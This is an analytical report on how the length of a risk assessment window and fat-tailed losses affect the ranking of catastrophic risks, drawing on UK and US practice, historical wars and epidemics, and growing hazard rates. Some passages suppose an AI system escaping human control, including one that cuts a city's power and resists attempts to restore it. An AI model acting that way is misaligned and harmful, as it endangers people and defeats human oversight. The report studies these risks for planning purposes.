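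In the UK's 2017 risk register, officials underestimated the severity of an outbreak like COVID-19, although their five-year window was long enough to include it. They gave both pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases a likelihood score of 4 out of 5. They expected a flu pandemic to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. For emerging diseases, the category that included new coronaviruses, they expected several thousand people to have symptoms and up to 100 to die. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths with COVID-19 as a listed cause. A ten-year window would not have helped, because officials had already rated the likelihood high. The flu scenario included a death toll of this size, but witnesses told the House of Lords that the government had concentrated too narrowly on flu.

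The chart also caps impact scores and groups all very low likelihoods together. Officials now give both the unknown pandemic and a failure of the drinking water supply an impact score of 5, the highest available. A disaster that killed most of the population would also get a 5. Likelihood band 1 covers everything below 0.2%, so a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance get the same score. The worst and rarest harms therefore all get the same two scores, even though their expected losses could differ by a factor of thousands.

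### Where the UK puts AI

The chart covers only *acute* risks, which the UK Government defines as discrete events that require a sudden emergency response. The government classes the evolving impact of AI as a *chronic* risk, along with climate change and antibiotic-resistant infections. Chronic risks wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years, and the government assesses them separately.

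AI still affects the chart indirectly. Each time officials update the register, the departments responsible for acute risks have to show how chronic risks such as AI make those acute risks worse. The government notes, for example, that attackers can use AI to automate cyberattacks, which makes the attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Officials can raise a listed attack's likelihood score if AI makes it more likely, but only for changes they expect within two years.

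This arrangement works better for attacks by people using AI than for loss of control. The new risks in the UK Government's 2026 guide include a cyberattack on water infrastructure, interference in democracy and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the global IT outage of July 2024, but not loss of control. Yet loss of control could begin as an acute event, as the government defines the term. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity and resisted attempts to restore it, the city would need an emergency response within hours. Existing plans for power cuts would help with the cold and the dark, but they would not cover how engineers could stop the system from causing another power cut.

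It is also unclear which window would apply. If a criminal used an AI system to cut off the power, officials would use the two-year window for malicious acts. If the same system cut off the power without anyone intending it, the event would presumably count as an accident, with a five-year window. Yet the government uses two years because malicious threats change quickly, and the system's abilities would change just as quickly in either case. Whether a risk is malicious is a reasonable guide to how quickly it changes when the other risks are floods and gas leaks, but a poor guide for accidents caused by a fast-moving technology.

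In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including them. He said that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department had its own AI risk register, which included loss of control. But he gave no likelihood or time frame for it, and a separate register does not list it alongside pandemics and blackouts, where ministers could compare them.

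The UK Government assesses chronic risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), its first dedicated study of medium- and long-term risks. The analysis covers 26 risks, and officials deliberately gave none a probability. They explain that traditional probabilistic methods work less well for risks that are spread across a whole society and last for years. Instead, they drew on published evidence, existing government scenarios and workshops about possible futures.

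The chapter on AI divides the future into "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties", without dates for either. In the short term, officials expect that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust and that easier access to AI could help less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace, and they see a possible arms race between countries. They warn that AI could advance faster than safety measures and link AI to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the chapter does not mention loss of control. The only specific time frame is in a general exercise in which organisations can imagine how any combination of chronic risks might develop one to twenty years ahead.

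This approach is reasonable for AI's effects on employment, where there is no single event whose probability anyone could estimate. It is less suitable for a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. By putting AI in a document without probabilities, officials avoid the cut-offs of the five bands, but readers can't judge whether an AI catastrophe deserves more attention than a flood. The World Economic Forum's respondents at least scored AI on the same scale as the other risks.

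### How the window changed

The official time horizon has shortened and then partly lengthened again. For the first National Security Risk Assessment, in 2010, officials looked both five and twenty years ahead. In the 2017 public register, they used five years. In the classified 2019 assessment, they used two years for every risk and sorted likelihoods into bands, each ten times as likely as the one before it.

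Roger Hargreaves, then head of the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment, defended the two-year window before the House of Lords committee. He said officials could give "a more nuanced story" about a risk over a shorter period, and were less certain which direction the risk would take over a longer one. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

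Whether Vallance was right depends on the risk. For hazards with constant rates, a common two-year window would have made all the probabilities look small but, as the first section of this report showed, would not have changed their order. A two-year window gives the wrong answer for a danger that builds up slowly or takes more than two years to prepare for. The House of Lords committee also concluded that the government was not properly accounting for risks that emerge over longer periods.

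Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for data science and AI, also told the committee that officials had a blind spot for how quickly a risk could go from unlikely to likely, which they called the "velocity" of the risk. An association of corporate risk managers wanted more frequent updates for the same reason. A longer time horizon alone would not have addressed either concern, because an assessor can look twenty years ahead and still be working from last year's view of the technology.

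Publication delays make frequent updates more important when the window is short. Officials completed the assessment behind the 2023 public register in 2022, so part of the two-year window for malicious risks had passed by the time companies read it.

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned engineers to review its 2019 method, including the timescales, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out the lessons. The Academy recommended setting the timeline for each assessment according to how sensitive the risk is to technological and social change, instead of using a standard interval. This advice seems to be mainly about how often to repeat an assessment, although the Academy also wanted reviews to encourage long-term planning. It also recommended that decision-makers pay more attention to impact and preparedness and less to likelihood, which would make the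 choice of window less important. They would still have to consider likelihood to justify spending more on a flood barrier than on a defence against an equally destructive but nearly impossible event.

The Academy reports that officials adopted many of its recommendations in the next assessment. In the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office extended the time horizon for non-malicious risks to five years because officials could assess them "with confidence over a longer timeframe", and kept the two-year horizon for malicious risks. By then it had also narrowed the bands from tenfold to fivefold steps.

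The longer window addressed part of the House of Lords' criticism, but it created the mismatch on the chart because it applied to only one kind of risk. Even when both kinds had the same window, Vallance had warned the committee that differences in how officials calculated the two kinds of likelihood could lead to "a potentially skewed planning and funding system". The narrower bands made the mismatch more visible, because a factor of 2.5 changes the score over about 60% of the range, compared with about 40% if the bands had tenfold steps.

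Another House of Lords committee examined the country's preparedness in *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November. It called for more planning and prevention, and noted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI was "supercharging" risks from cyberattacks to biological weapons. The main recommendations in its summary include a cabinet minister for resilience, an annual statement by the prime minister and compulsory stress tests for companies, but none would change the two-year or five-year windows.

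### A thirty-year window in American law

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires the government to obtain expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next thirty years. A catastrophe with a constant 0.1% annual chance has a 0.5% chance of happening within five years, which would put it in band 2 on the British scale, and a 3.0% chance within thirty, which would put it in band 3.

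A thirty-year total does not show when the danger arises. A 3% chance could come from the same small risk every year or almost entirely from the final decade, and a government would prepare differently for each. The American law partly addresses this by also requiring an assessment of whether the risk is likely to rise or fall over the next ten years. RAND, a research organisation, published its assessment in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It examined AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts, and RAND judged that global catastrophic risk as a whole would probably increase over the coming decade. Knowing the direction of change over ten years is more useful for planning than a thirty-year total alone, but much less precise than a year-by-year estimate for AI would be.

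### Why emergency planners use short windows

The UK Government writes its risk register for professionals in risk and resilience, including those in businesses and charities. Local partnerships of police, health services and councils use the classified version to draw up their own emergency plans. These people need to know how many generators to buy and which staff to train. A long-range estimate would add little to those decisions, especially since forecasts become less reliable further ahead and planners can adjust when a new edition comes out.

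Officials also don't need to predict the cause of every emergency. Many disasters have the same consequences, such as loss of power or a surge in hospital patients, so they combine the consequences of all listed risks into a common set of planning assumptions. A hospital with a working generator can use it after a storm, a cyberattack or an accident caused by AI. The hospital may be just as well prepared even if officials leave one unlikely cause off the list.

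This defence works best when people can prepare quickly and recover afterwards. It is weaker when a safeguard has a long *lead time*, the time between deciding on it and having it work. If a safeguard takes six years to build, a government that waits for the danger to appear in a five-year window will finish too late. Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that examined the system during the pandemic that the government used its risk assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies and clean up after them, but less consistently to make decisions about prevention.

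Prevention matters most for a permanent loss of control, because afterwards people could not correct the systems that caused it. Generators and trained crews might save lives in the first weeks but would not restore control. A government can reasonably keep its two-year and five-year windows for emergency planners and also use a longer one to decide which safeguards it needs to start building now.

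## Why short records understate fat-tailed losses

When losses have a fat tail, a short observation record probably misses the rare events that cause much of the damage, and so understates the losses. A longer assessment window does not correct this error, and its size depends on how fat the tail is.

### The Pareto distribution and the tail index

The simplest fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth. It covers events above some minimum size m:

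chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^a

The tail index is a, as in the flood formulas. When a is 0.5, losses above $10 million are only about three times as common as losses above $100 million.

If the index is above 1, the mean loss is m × a/(a − 1). *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives a formula for how much of the total comes from the largest events. The largest fraction p of events accounts for this share of the expected loss:

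share = p^(1 − 1/a)

The "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, holds when the tail index is about 1.16. (*Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives the figure as 2.16, because physicists often quote the tail index plus one.) With the same index, the largest 1% of events account for 53% of the expected loss.

| Tail index | Share of expected loss from the largest 1% of events | Growth in the typical largest loss when the record is ten times as long |
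|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 4.6 times |
| 1.16 | 53% | 7.3 times |
| 0.5 | mean is infinite | 100 times |

### What a two-year record misses

Suppose one kind of AI failure happens five times a year, and its costs follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and a tail index of 1.16. The mean cost is $7.25 million, so the expected loss is about $36 million a year. But half of the failures cost less than about $1.8 million, and only 1% cost more than $53 million.

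A two-year record contains ten failures, and there is a 90% chance (0.99^10) that none of them is among the most expensive 1%. Assessors whose records contain none of these extreme failures will find a mean cost of $3.4 million on average, less than half the true mean. The other 10% of assessors will have at least one in their record. Extreme failures cost $384 million on average, so a single one typically pushes the estimate far above the true mean. These errors balance out across many assessors, but any one assessor will probably underestimate the mean. Even a ten-year record has a 61% chance of containing no extreme failures.

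Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates the problem by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would see long runs of tiny people and greatly underestimate the average until they measured a giant.

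The largest loss on record also depends on the length of the record. Among n events, the largest is typically about the size that one event in n exceeds. Setting (m/x)^a equal to 1/n gives

typical largest loss ≈ m × n^(1/a)

In the example, the largest loss so far is about $7 million after two years, $29 million after ten and $117 million after fifty. It grows sixteenfold even though the failures become no more frequent or dangerous. Someone who tracks only the largest loss could easily mistake this growth for a worsening trend.

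### When the average never settles

If the tail index is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The average of a real record is still finite, but it does not converge as the record grows. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, notes that for an index below 1, the largest event and the total of all events both grow as n^(1/a), where n is the number of events and a is the tail index. With an index of 0.5, a record ten times as long typically has a total loss a hundred times as large, so the average loss per year is ten times as large.

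The same arithmetic applies to future losses, which limits the benchmark in the first section. The comparison of expected losses there did not depend on the window, but that result requires each harm to have a finite mean severity. When the window grows from two years to ten, the total loss from a harm with steady losses grows fivefold, while the typical total loss from a harm with a tail index of 0.5 grows about 25-fold. If assessors rank the two harms by typical total loss, a longer window can reverse the order, even though both hazard rates are constant.

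The damage from any real harm is finite, because there is only so much to destroy. But the limit may be so far above any recorded loss that the data look the same as they would without one.

### Wars and epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 armed conflicts of the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. For conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated a tail index of about 0.67, which would imply an infinite mean. But a war can't kill more than the world's population, then 7.2 billion, so they stretched the scale of deaths to move that limit to infinity. This hardly changes the figures for past wars, which are far below the limit. They then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, which hydrologists use for flows above a threshold, and converted the results back to real deaths.

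To compare wars from different centuries, they also scaled each death toll to today's population. Among wars that killed more than 145,000 people after scaling, the average in the historical record was 17.7 million deaths. The fitted curve gave an average of 36.9 million, about twice as many, because it allows for wars larger than any so far. So even a record that covers about 2,000 years and probably includes the largest wars may reflect only about half of the expected harm.

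Historians' death tolls are often little better than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated the estimate 100,000 times, each time leaving out up to 10% of the large conflicts at random. The index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the trials.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for almost two-fifths of the deaths. The estimated tail index is about 0.62, and allowing for epidemics larger than those on record raises the average to 7 million.

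Corral reanalysed the epidemic data and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits them equally well. A log-normal distribution has a finite mean, so the evidence for an infinite mean is weak. Corral also pointed out that the list is badly incomplete, with only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485.

A short record would mislead assessors under either of the disputed curves. Corral's log-normal curve is extremely wide. With the values he fitted, and with deaths capped at the world's population, the largest 1% of epidemics would still cause roughly 80% of the expected deaths.

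### How long must a peace last to count as evidence?

No war since 1945 has matched the scale of the two world wars, and many scholars think the risk has fallen. Clauset tested this using the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War, a standard dataset. The tail index for battle deaths was about 0.53. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

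| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were about half as frequent after 1939 as before. To test whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. He kept each war's start date but drew its size at random from the whole record, so the risk of a large war never changed. In 62% of these histories, at least one stretch was as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003.

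He then extended the simulations into the future, assuming that large wars would continue at the slower postwar rate. The peace would become statistically significant at the usual 5% level only after about another hundred years. An earlier version of the analysis gave 100 to 140 years, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even with no large wars after 2003, the peace would reach that threshold only a few decades sooner.

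This shows only that the number and size of wars are weak evidence either way about whether the risk has changed. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might need less time to detect a change.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found that the distribution of war sizes has changed over time. Their method didn't require them to assume the dates of the changes or the shape of the distribution in advance. In the Correlates of War data, they found one shift just before the First World War and another just after the Second, as well as signs of changes around the 1830s and in 1994.

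The two results can be reconciled because Clauset compared the postwar years with the whole record, whereas Fagan and colleagues compared them with the violent decades just before. Clauset's counts imply nine large wars from 1823 to 1913, or one every ten years, which is not much more frequent than one every 12.8 years. The world may well have been safer after 1950 than between 1910 and 1950, but not much safer than in the nineteenth century. An assessor with data only from 1910–1950 would have overestimated the risk for the rest of the century.

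### Four years without an AI catastrophe

People have used chatbots on a mass scale for about four years, and no AI-caused event has killed a million people. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one event with more than 95% probability, so 3/n is the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence.

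For four years without an event, the limit is 0.75 events a year, or one every sixteen months. At that rate, the chance of at least one event would be 78% over the next two years and 98% over the next five. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, so the record rules out almost none of the rates people disagree about. Someone who thinks the rate is 10% a year and someone who thinks it is one in a million would both have expected no events in the past four years. It would take 300 years without an event to bring the limit down to 1% a year.

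The record of smaller events can tighten the limit on larger ones if both have the same causes. If assessors agree that no AI-caused event has killed a thousand people, the limit of 0.75 a year applies to events that kill at least a thousand. With a tail index of 0.5, events a thousand times larger are about 32 times rarer, which would put the limit for a million deaths at 0.024 a year, or one every 42 years. This reasoning is plausible for cyberattacks on hospitals, where small and large attacks work in similar ways, but much less plausible for loss of control.

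### Are AI losses fat-tailed?

The most direct way to tell how fat-tailed AI losses are would be to estimate a tail index from past losses, but the data are not good enough. The MIT AI Incident Tracker has severity ratings for about 1,500 reported incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these ratings as ordinal, so a higher rating is worse but not by any known amount, and a tail index depends on those amounts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that there is rarely a single authoritative source for the size of an AI harm, and that the evidence sometimes cannot support even an order-of-magnitude estimate.

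In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) assumes fat-tailed risk when deciding what evidence safety researchers should demand. That is a sensible precaution when setting standards of proof, but an assessor who wants to rank harms needs to know which ones have fat tails.

Insurers have begun to look for signs of heavy-tailed losses from AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that losses from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could become heavy-tailed if companies do little to control the worst risks. They estimate that incidents have become rarer relative to use, but that the costliest ones are getting worse. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, with tens of millions of dollars in lost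 contracts at stake.

The growing number of incidents would have raised the largest loss even if the distribution of losses had stayed the same. Trout and colleagues' index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. With a tail index of 1.16, four times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss about three times as large. The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far bigger than that, but two selected cases are not enough to establish a trend.

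How AI failures spread is better evidence than a short record. Wars are a useful comparison. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly death tolls from 1946 to 2008 to find out why a few wars become so large. The number of deaths in a war often multiplied from one year to the next, and a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. Simulations without these swings produced too few very large wars. Such repeated multiplication tends to create fat tails because a few events go through several large increases in a row.

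Some AI harms could multiply in a similar way, such as a malicious program that copies itself between computers or an engineered virus that spreads from person to person. A single fault could also affect many users at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. They compare this with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which is estimated to have cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

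Other AI harms have built-in limits. A chatbot that gives one patient bad medical advice usually harms only that patient. Assessors therefore have good reason to expect fat tails from harms that can spread or that affect many users through a shared model, and less reason to expect them from other harms.

### Does crossing a threshold produce a fat tail?

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect fat tails. In the model, some property of an AI system varies at random, such as its computing resources or the intensity of attacks on it. The system stays in a safe state and does no damage until that property crosses a critical threshold, when it jumps to a dangerous state.

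Perrier's theorem equates the chance of a loss greater than some large amount y with the chance that the property exceeds the threshold by at least a certain margin, which shrinks to zero as y grows. Perrier concludes that limiting the chance of an enormous loss is effectively the same as limiting the chance of crossing the threshold. If that were true, engineers could estimate the risk of a catastrophe from how often systems cross the threshold, even with no catastrophes on record.

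The proof assumes that damage rises towards infinity as the property approaches the threshold from above, and so is smaller further away. A loss above y therefore requires the property to land within the margin just above the threshold.

For example, suppose a system has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. If it crosses, its distance d past the threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the damage is 1/d million dollars. A loss above $10 million requires the system to cross with d below 0.1, which has a 1% chance. A loss above $1 billion requires it to cross with d below 0.001, which has a 0.01% chance. The probability of exceeding a given loss approaches zero as that loss increases, but the chance of crossing stays at 10%.

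Later in the proof, Perrier switches to a case in which damage increases with the property's distance past the threshold. Larger losses then require a greater distance, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that the required distance shrinks as losses grow. In this case the threshold does not create a fat tail, but the losses can have one if the property does. If the property has an upper limit, so do the losses.

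The first case can be repaired by using the chance that the property lands between the threshold and the margin. If damage is proportional to 1/d^k, where d is the distance from the threshold, and the property has some chance of landing arbitrarily close to the threshold on the dangerous side, the losses have a Pareto tail with an index of 1/k. The index is 1 in the example, where k = 1, and would be 0.5 if k were 2. So a threshold can produce a very fat tail, but only if damage rises sharply near it, and engineers cannot learn whether it does by counting crossings.

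Part of the original claim is still useful. In Perrier's model, damage requires a crossing, so a catastrophe can't be more likely than a crossing. If engineers keep the chance of a crossing below one in 10,000, the chance of a catastrophe is also below one in 10,000.

### Adding imagined events to the record

If the worst events are missing from the record, assessors can try to imagine them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to do this. The method was inspired by a US government programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one of these attacks, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and the insurers are told the street corner, the amount of caesium and the wind speed.

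For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters would then estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost, and decision-makers would combine the estimates. Repeating the process would move events from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed". Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters. They expect the method to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a frightening scenario may look less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

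Their mathematical model starts from the *compound Poisson process*, which insurers often use. Events arrive at random at a constant average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the losses are added up. Their simplest example uses an exponential distribution for the sizes, in which the largest 1% of events account for less than 6% of the expected loss. This simplifies the algebra, and they go on to a more general model, but applying the simple version to AI would leave out the fat tail that makes the scenarios necessary.

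This approach resembles the way seismologists add up possible earthquakes, and both are weakest at estimating how often each event happens. Underwriters know a lot about the cost of a week without electricity, so they can probably estimate the damage from many AI scenarios fairly well, but they have no special knowledge of how often an AI system might escape human control. The scenarios are still better than a four-year record, which leaves out any event that didn't happen in those years and so in effect gives it a probability of zero.

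### Expected loss depends on where the tail ends

Assessors who include very large events have to decide how large the largest could be. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes a deliberately naive model that extends a power law for biological and chemical attacks, with a tail index of 0.5, up to attacks that kill more than five billion people. In this model, the chance that any one attack is that deadly is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the smallest attack kills one person and deaths cannot exceed a cap of H, the expected number of deaths per attack is 2√H − 1. Raising the cap from one million to five billion therefore raises the expected deaths per attack from about 2,000 to about 141,000, even though the record of past attacks is the same.

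The economist Martin Weitzman identified a similar problem in climate policy in 2009. His "dismal theorem" assumes that the probability of extreme warming has a fat tail, and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. If so, there is no limit to what society should give up now to have a little more in the worst futures. Economists can avoid this result by capping how bad things could get, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which they cannot determine from the data.

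William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. He objected mainly to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit. That would imply that people should pay almost anything to remove even a minuscule chance of extinction, which they plainly don't. This is a good reason to reject an infinite answer, but finite answers such as 2,000 and 141,000 still depend on the cap.

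The cap matters little when people roughly agree on it. When Cirillo and Taleb raised their cap for wars from 7.2 billion to 9 billion people, the estimated mean rose by only 9%, from 36.9 million to 40.4 million. People could disagree much more about the cap for a permanent loss of control, because one assessor might count only the people alive at the time and another might include all the generations that would have followed.

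Ranking risks by measures that don't depend on the cap can avoid some of this. One such measure is the chance that harm within the window exceeds a stated level, such as a million deaths. Another is the return level from flood engineering, which is finite even when the mean is not. Both ignore how far a loss goes beyond the chosen level, as the insurers' 200-year rule does, but using several levels, such as a thousand, a million and a billion deaths, reduces this problem.

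Assessors who still want to use expected loss can work out the cap at which the ranking changes. Suppose that one harm steadily kills 10,000 people a year in small accidents, while another consists of one attack a year with the tail described above. The attacks rank higher only if the cap is above about 25 million deaths. Two assessors who put the cap at one billion and eight billion would therefore both rank the attacks higher, so they don't need to agree on the cap.

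## Hazards that grow during the window

If a harm's hazard rate is rising, even a perfect estimate of today's rate will be too low for the assessment window, and the error grows with the length of the window. A longer window can then change which of two harms is more probable, which cannot happen when both hazard rates are constant.

### From a growing rate to a window probability

To find the window probability when the rate changes, imagine cutting the window into steps so short that the rate barely moves within any one of them. The chance of an event in a step is the rate at that moment multiplied by the length of the step. The chance of getting through the whole window is the product of the chances of getting through each step. As the steps shrink, this product approaches e^(−Λ), where Λ is the *cumulative hazard*, the rate added up over the whole window:

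window probability = 1 − e^(−Λ)

If the harm can recur, Λ is also the expected number of events. For a constant rate r and a window of H years, Λ is r × H, and for rare events the result is almost the same as with the engineers' formula for floods. If the rate starts at r and grows exponentially, it reaches r × e^(gt) after t years, and adding it up gives

Λ = r × (e^(gH) − 1)/g

The growth rate g is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the doubling time in years.

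Suppose a hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every year. Over two years Λ is 0.001 × (4 − 1)/0.693, or 0.0043, so the window probability is 0.4%. (Adding 0.1% for the first year and 0.2% for the second gives only 0.3%, because it leaves out the rise within each year.) Over five years the probability is 4.4%, and over ten years it is 77%.

An assessor who used the two-year figure and assumed that the next eight years would be like the first two would estimate a ten-year risk of about 2%, when the true figure is 36 times as high. Extending the five-year figure to ten years in the same way gives 8.6%, which is still far too low. About three-quarters of the ten-year cumulative hazard falls in the last two years, which neither shorter window includes.

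At today's rate, engineers would call this harm a 1-in-1,000-year event. If the growth continues, the expected number of events reaches one after 9.4 years.

### When the growing hazard overtakes a constant one

A hazard that stays at 1% a year starts out ten times as likely as this one. The growing hazard's rate passes 1% a year after 3.3 years, but its probability over the whole window catches up only after about 5.2 years, because its rate was lower in the early years. Assessors with windows of two or five years would therefore rank the constant hazard higher. Assessors with a ten-year window would rank the growing hazard higher, because its probability over that window is 77%, compared with 9.5% for the constant one.

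On the British risk register, the growing hazard would fall one band below the constant one over a two-year window, in the same band over five years, and one band above it over ten.

When one hazard grows, the ranking by expected loss can now depend on the window's length too. If both harms can recur and are equally severe, the order changes at the same 5.2 years. If the growing harm is five times as severe, it changes at 1.8 years. If it is ten times as severe, the growing harm ranks first for every window, because its expected annual loss starts equal to the other's and then exceeds it. An assessor who is confident that the growing harm is much more severe may therefore not need to decide how far ahead to look.

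### Other paths from the same starting point

These results depend heavily on the assumed growth. If the rate doubles every three years instead of every year, the ten-year probability is 3.9% instead of 77%, and the growing hazard overtakes the constant one after 15.6 years instead of 5.2. With a tenfold difference in starting rates, overtaking takes about 5.2 doublings, however long each doubling lasts.

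Growth may also stop. Suppose the rate doubles every year for five years, reaching 3.2% a year, and then halves every year as defences improve. The chance of at least one event is 8.6% over ten years and only 8.7% over all time.

| Path of the hazard rate | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% a year | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Starts at 0.1%, doubles every three years | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
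| Starts at 0.1%, doubles yearly for five years, then halves yearly | 0.4% | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Starts at 0.1%, doubles every year | 0.4% | 4.4% | 77% |
| Constant at 1% a year | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

The rising-and-falling hazard is more likely than the constant 1% hazard to cause harm only for windows between about 5.3 and 8.7 years. Assessors who tried windows of two, five and ten years would rank it lower every time and could wrongly conclude that the choice of window doesn't affect the ranking.

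For the first five years, this path is identical to the one that keeps doubling, so even an assessor who knew the exact rate throughout those years could not tell from it which path the hazard was on. Yet the ten-year probabilities differ by a factor of nine. To tell the paths apart, the assessor would have to know why the rate was rising and whether the cause would last.

Errors in the starting rate matter less when growth is fast. If an assessor assumes a starting rate of 0.1% a year but the true rate is 0.01%, and the rate doubles every year, the risk reaches any given level 3.3 years later than the assessor expected. This is a serious error for a ten-year window, where the true probability is 14% rather than 77%, but it would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to prepare at all within the next generation.

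### The best-known exponential hazard is human death

Actuaries have used exponential hazard rates for two centuries. In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz, who worked for a London insurer, showed that the death rate rises exponentially over much of adult life. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015), a commentary on Gompertz's paper, cites a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at several dates. Death rates in early life differed greatly among these populations, but after age 40 they doubled about every eight years in all of them. In house mice the doubling time is 220 days.

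Even this unusually regular growth does not continue indefinitely. Gompertz noticed that from the age of 92 the annual death rate in his tables was almost constant, at about 25%. According to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, the slowdown begins after about 80. Faulty data can make death rates at the oldest ages look lower than they are, so part of the levelling-off may not be real. Demographers with records of millions of deaths find it hard to say when growth slows, so an assessor with a handful of incidents cannot expect to predict when a hazard's growth will slow. It must slow eventually, however. If the hazard in the worked case kept doubling for twenty years, it would cause about a thousand disasters a year, and people would surely have done something about it by then.

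Studies of death rates distinguish a hazard's level from its growth rate. Australian prisoners of war in Japanese camps in 1945 died at much higher rates than civilians at home, but Kirkwood reports that the rates rose with age at the same pace in both groups, so the camps had raised the level of the hazard without changing its growth rate. In fruit flies, changing the diet also shifts only the level, while changing the temperature alters the growth rate.

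The difference matters when choosing safeguards. In the worked case, a safeguard that halved the rate at every moment would lower the ten-year probability from 77% to 52%, which amounts to a one-year delay. A safeguard that slowed the growth, so that the rate doubled every three years, would lower it to 3.9%. Over two years, however, halving the rate gives a slightly lower probability than slowing its growth, 0.22% compared with 0.25%. An assessor with a two-year window would therefore choose the safeguard that is far less effective over ten years.

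### Growing floods and the meaning of a return period

Hydrologists face the same problem when a changing climate or new buildings upstream make floods more frequent. Read and Vogel (2016), in *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards*, applied the actuaries' methods to floods, storms and other natural hazards. They set each year's hazard rate equal to the chance that an event that year would exceed a chosen size, then added up the rates as above.

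In one of their examples, an event initially has a return period of 500 years, and event sizes grow by 10% per decade. The expected number of events reaches one after about 36 years, instead of the 500 it would take without growth. By then, their formula puts the annual chance of such an event at about 7%. A modest trend in size can therefore greatly change how often events exceed a fixed threshold.

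Read and Vogel also found that a trend has more effect when events vary less in size. If every loss in a Pareto distribution doubles in size, losses above any high level become 32 times as frequent when the tail index is 5, but only 1.4 times as frequent when it is 0.5, which means a much fatter tail. Doubling the number of events doubles the frequency of losses above that level whatever the index. For harms with very fat tails, an assessor should therefore give more weight to growth in the number of events than to growth in their typical size.

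If the hazard rate changes over time, "return period" is ambiguous. Engineers can define it as the average wait until the next event or as the time in which they expect one event. The two are equal if the rate is constant. In the worked case, the average wait is 8.6 years and the expected number of events reaches one after 9.4 years, while the inverse of today's rate is 1,000 years.

Hydrologists calculate the average wait by adding up the chances that no event has happened yet:

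average wait = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

where p₁ is the chance of an event in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second, and so on without end.

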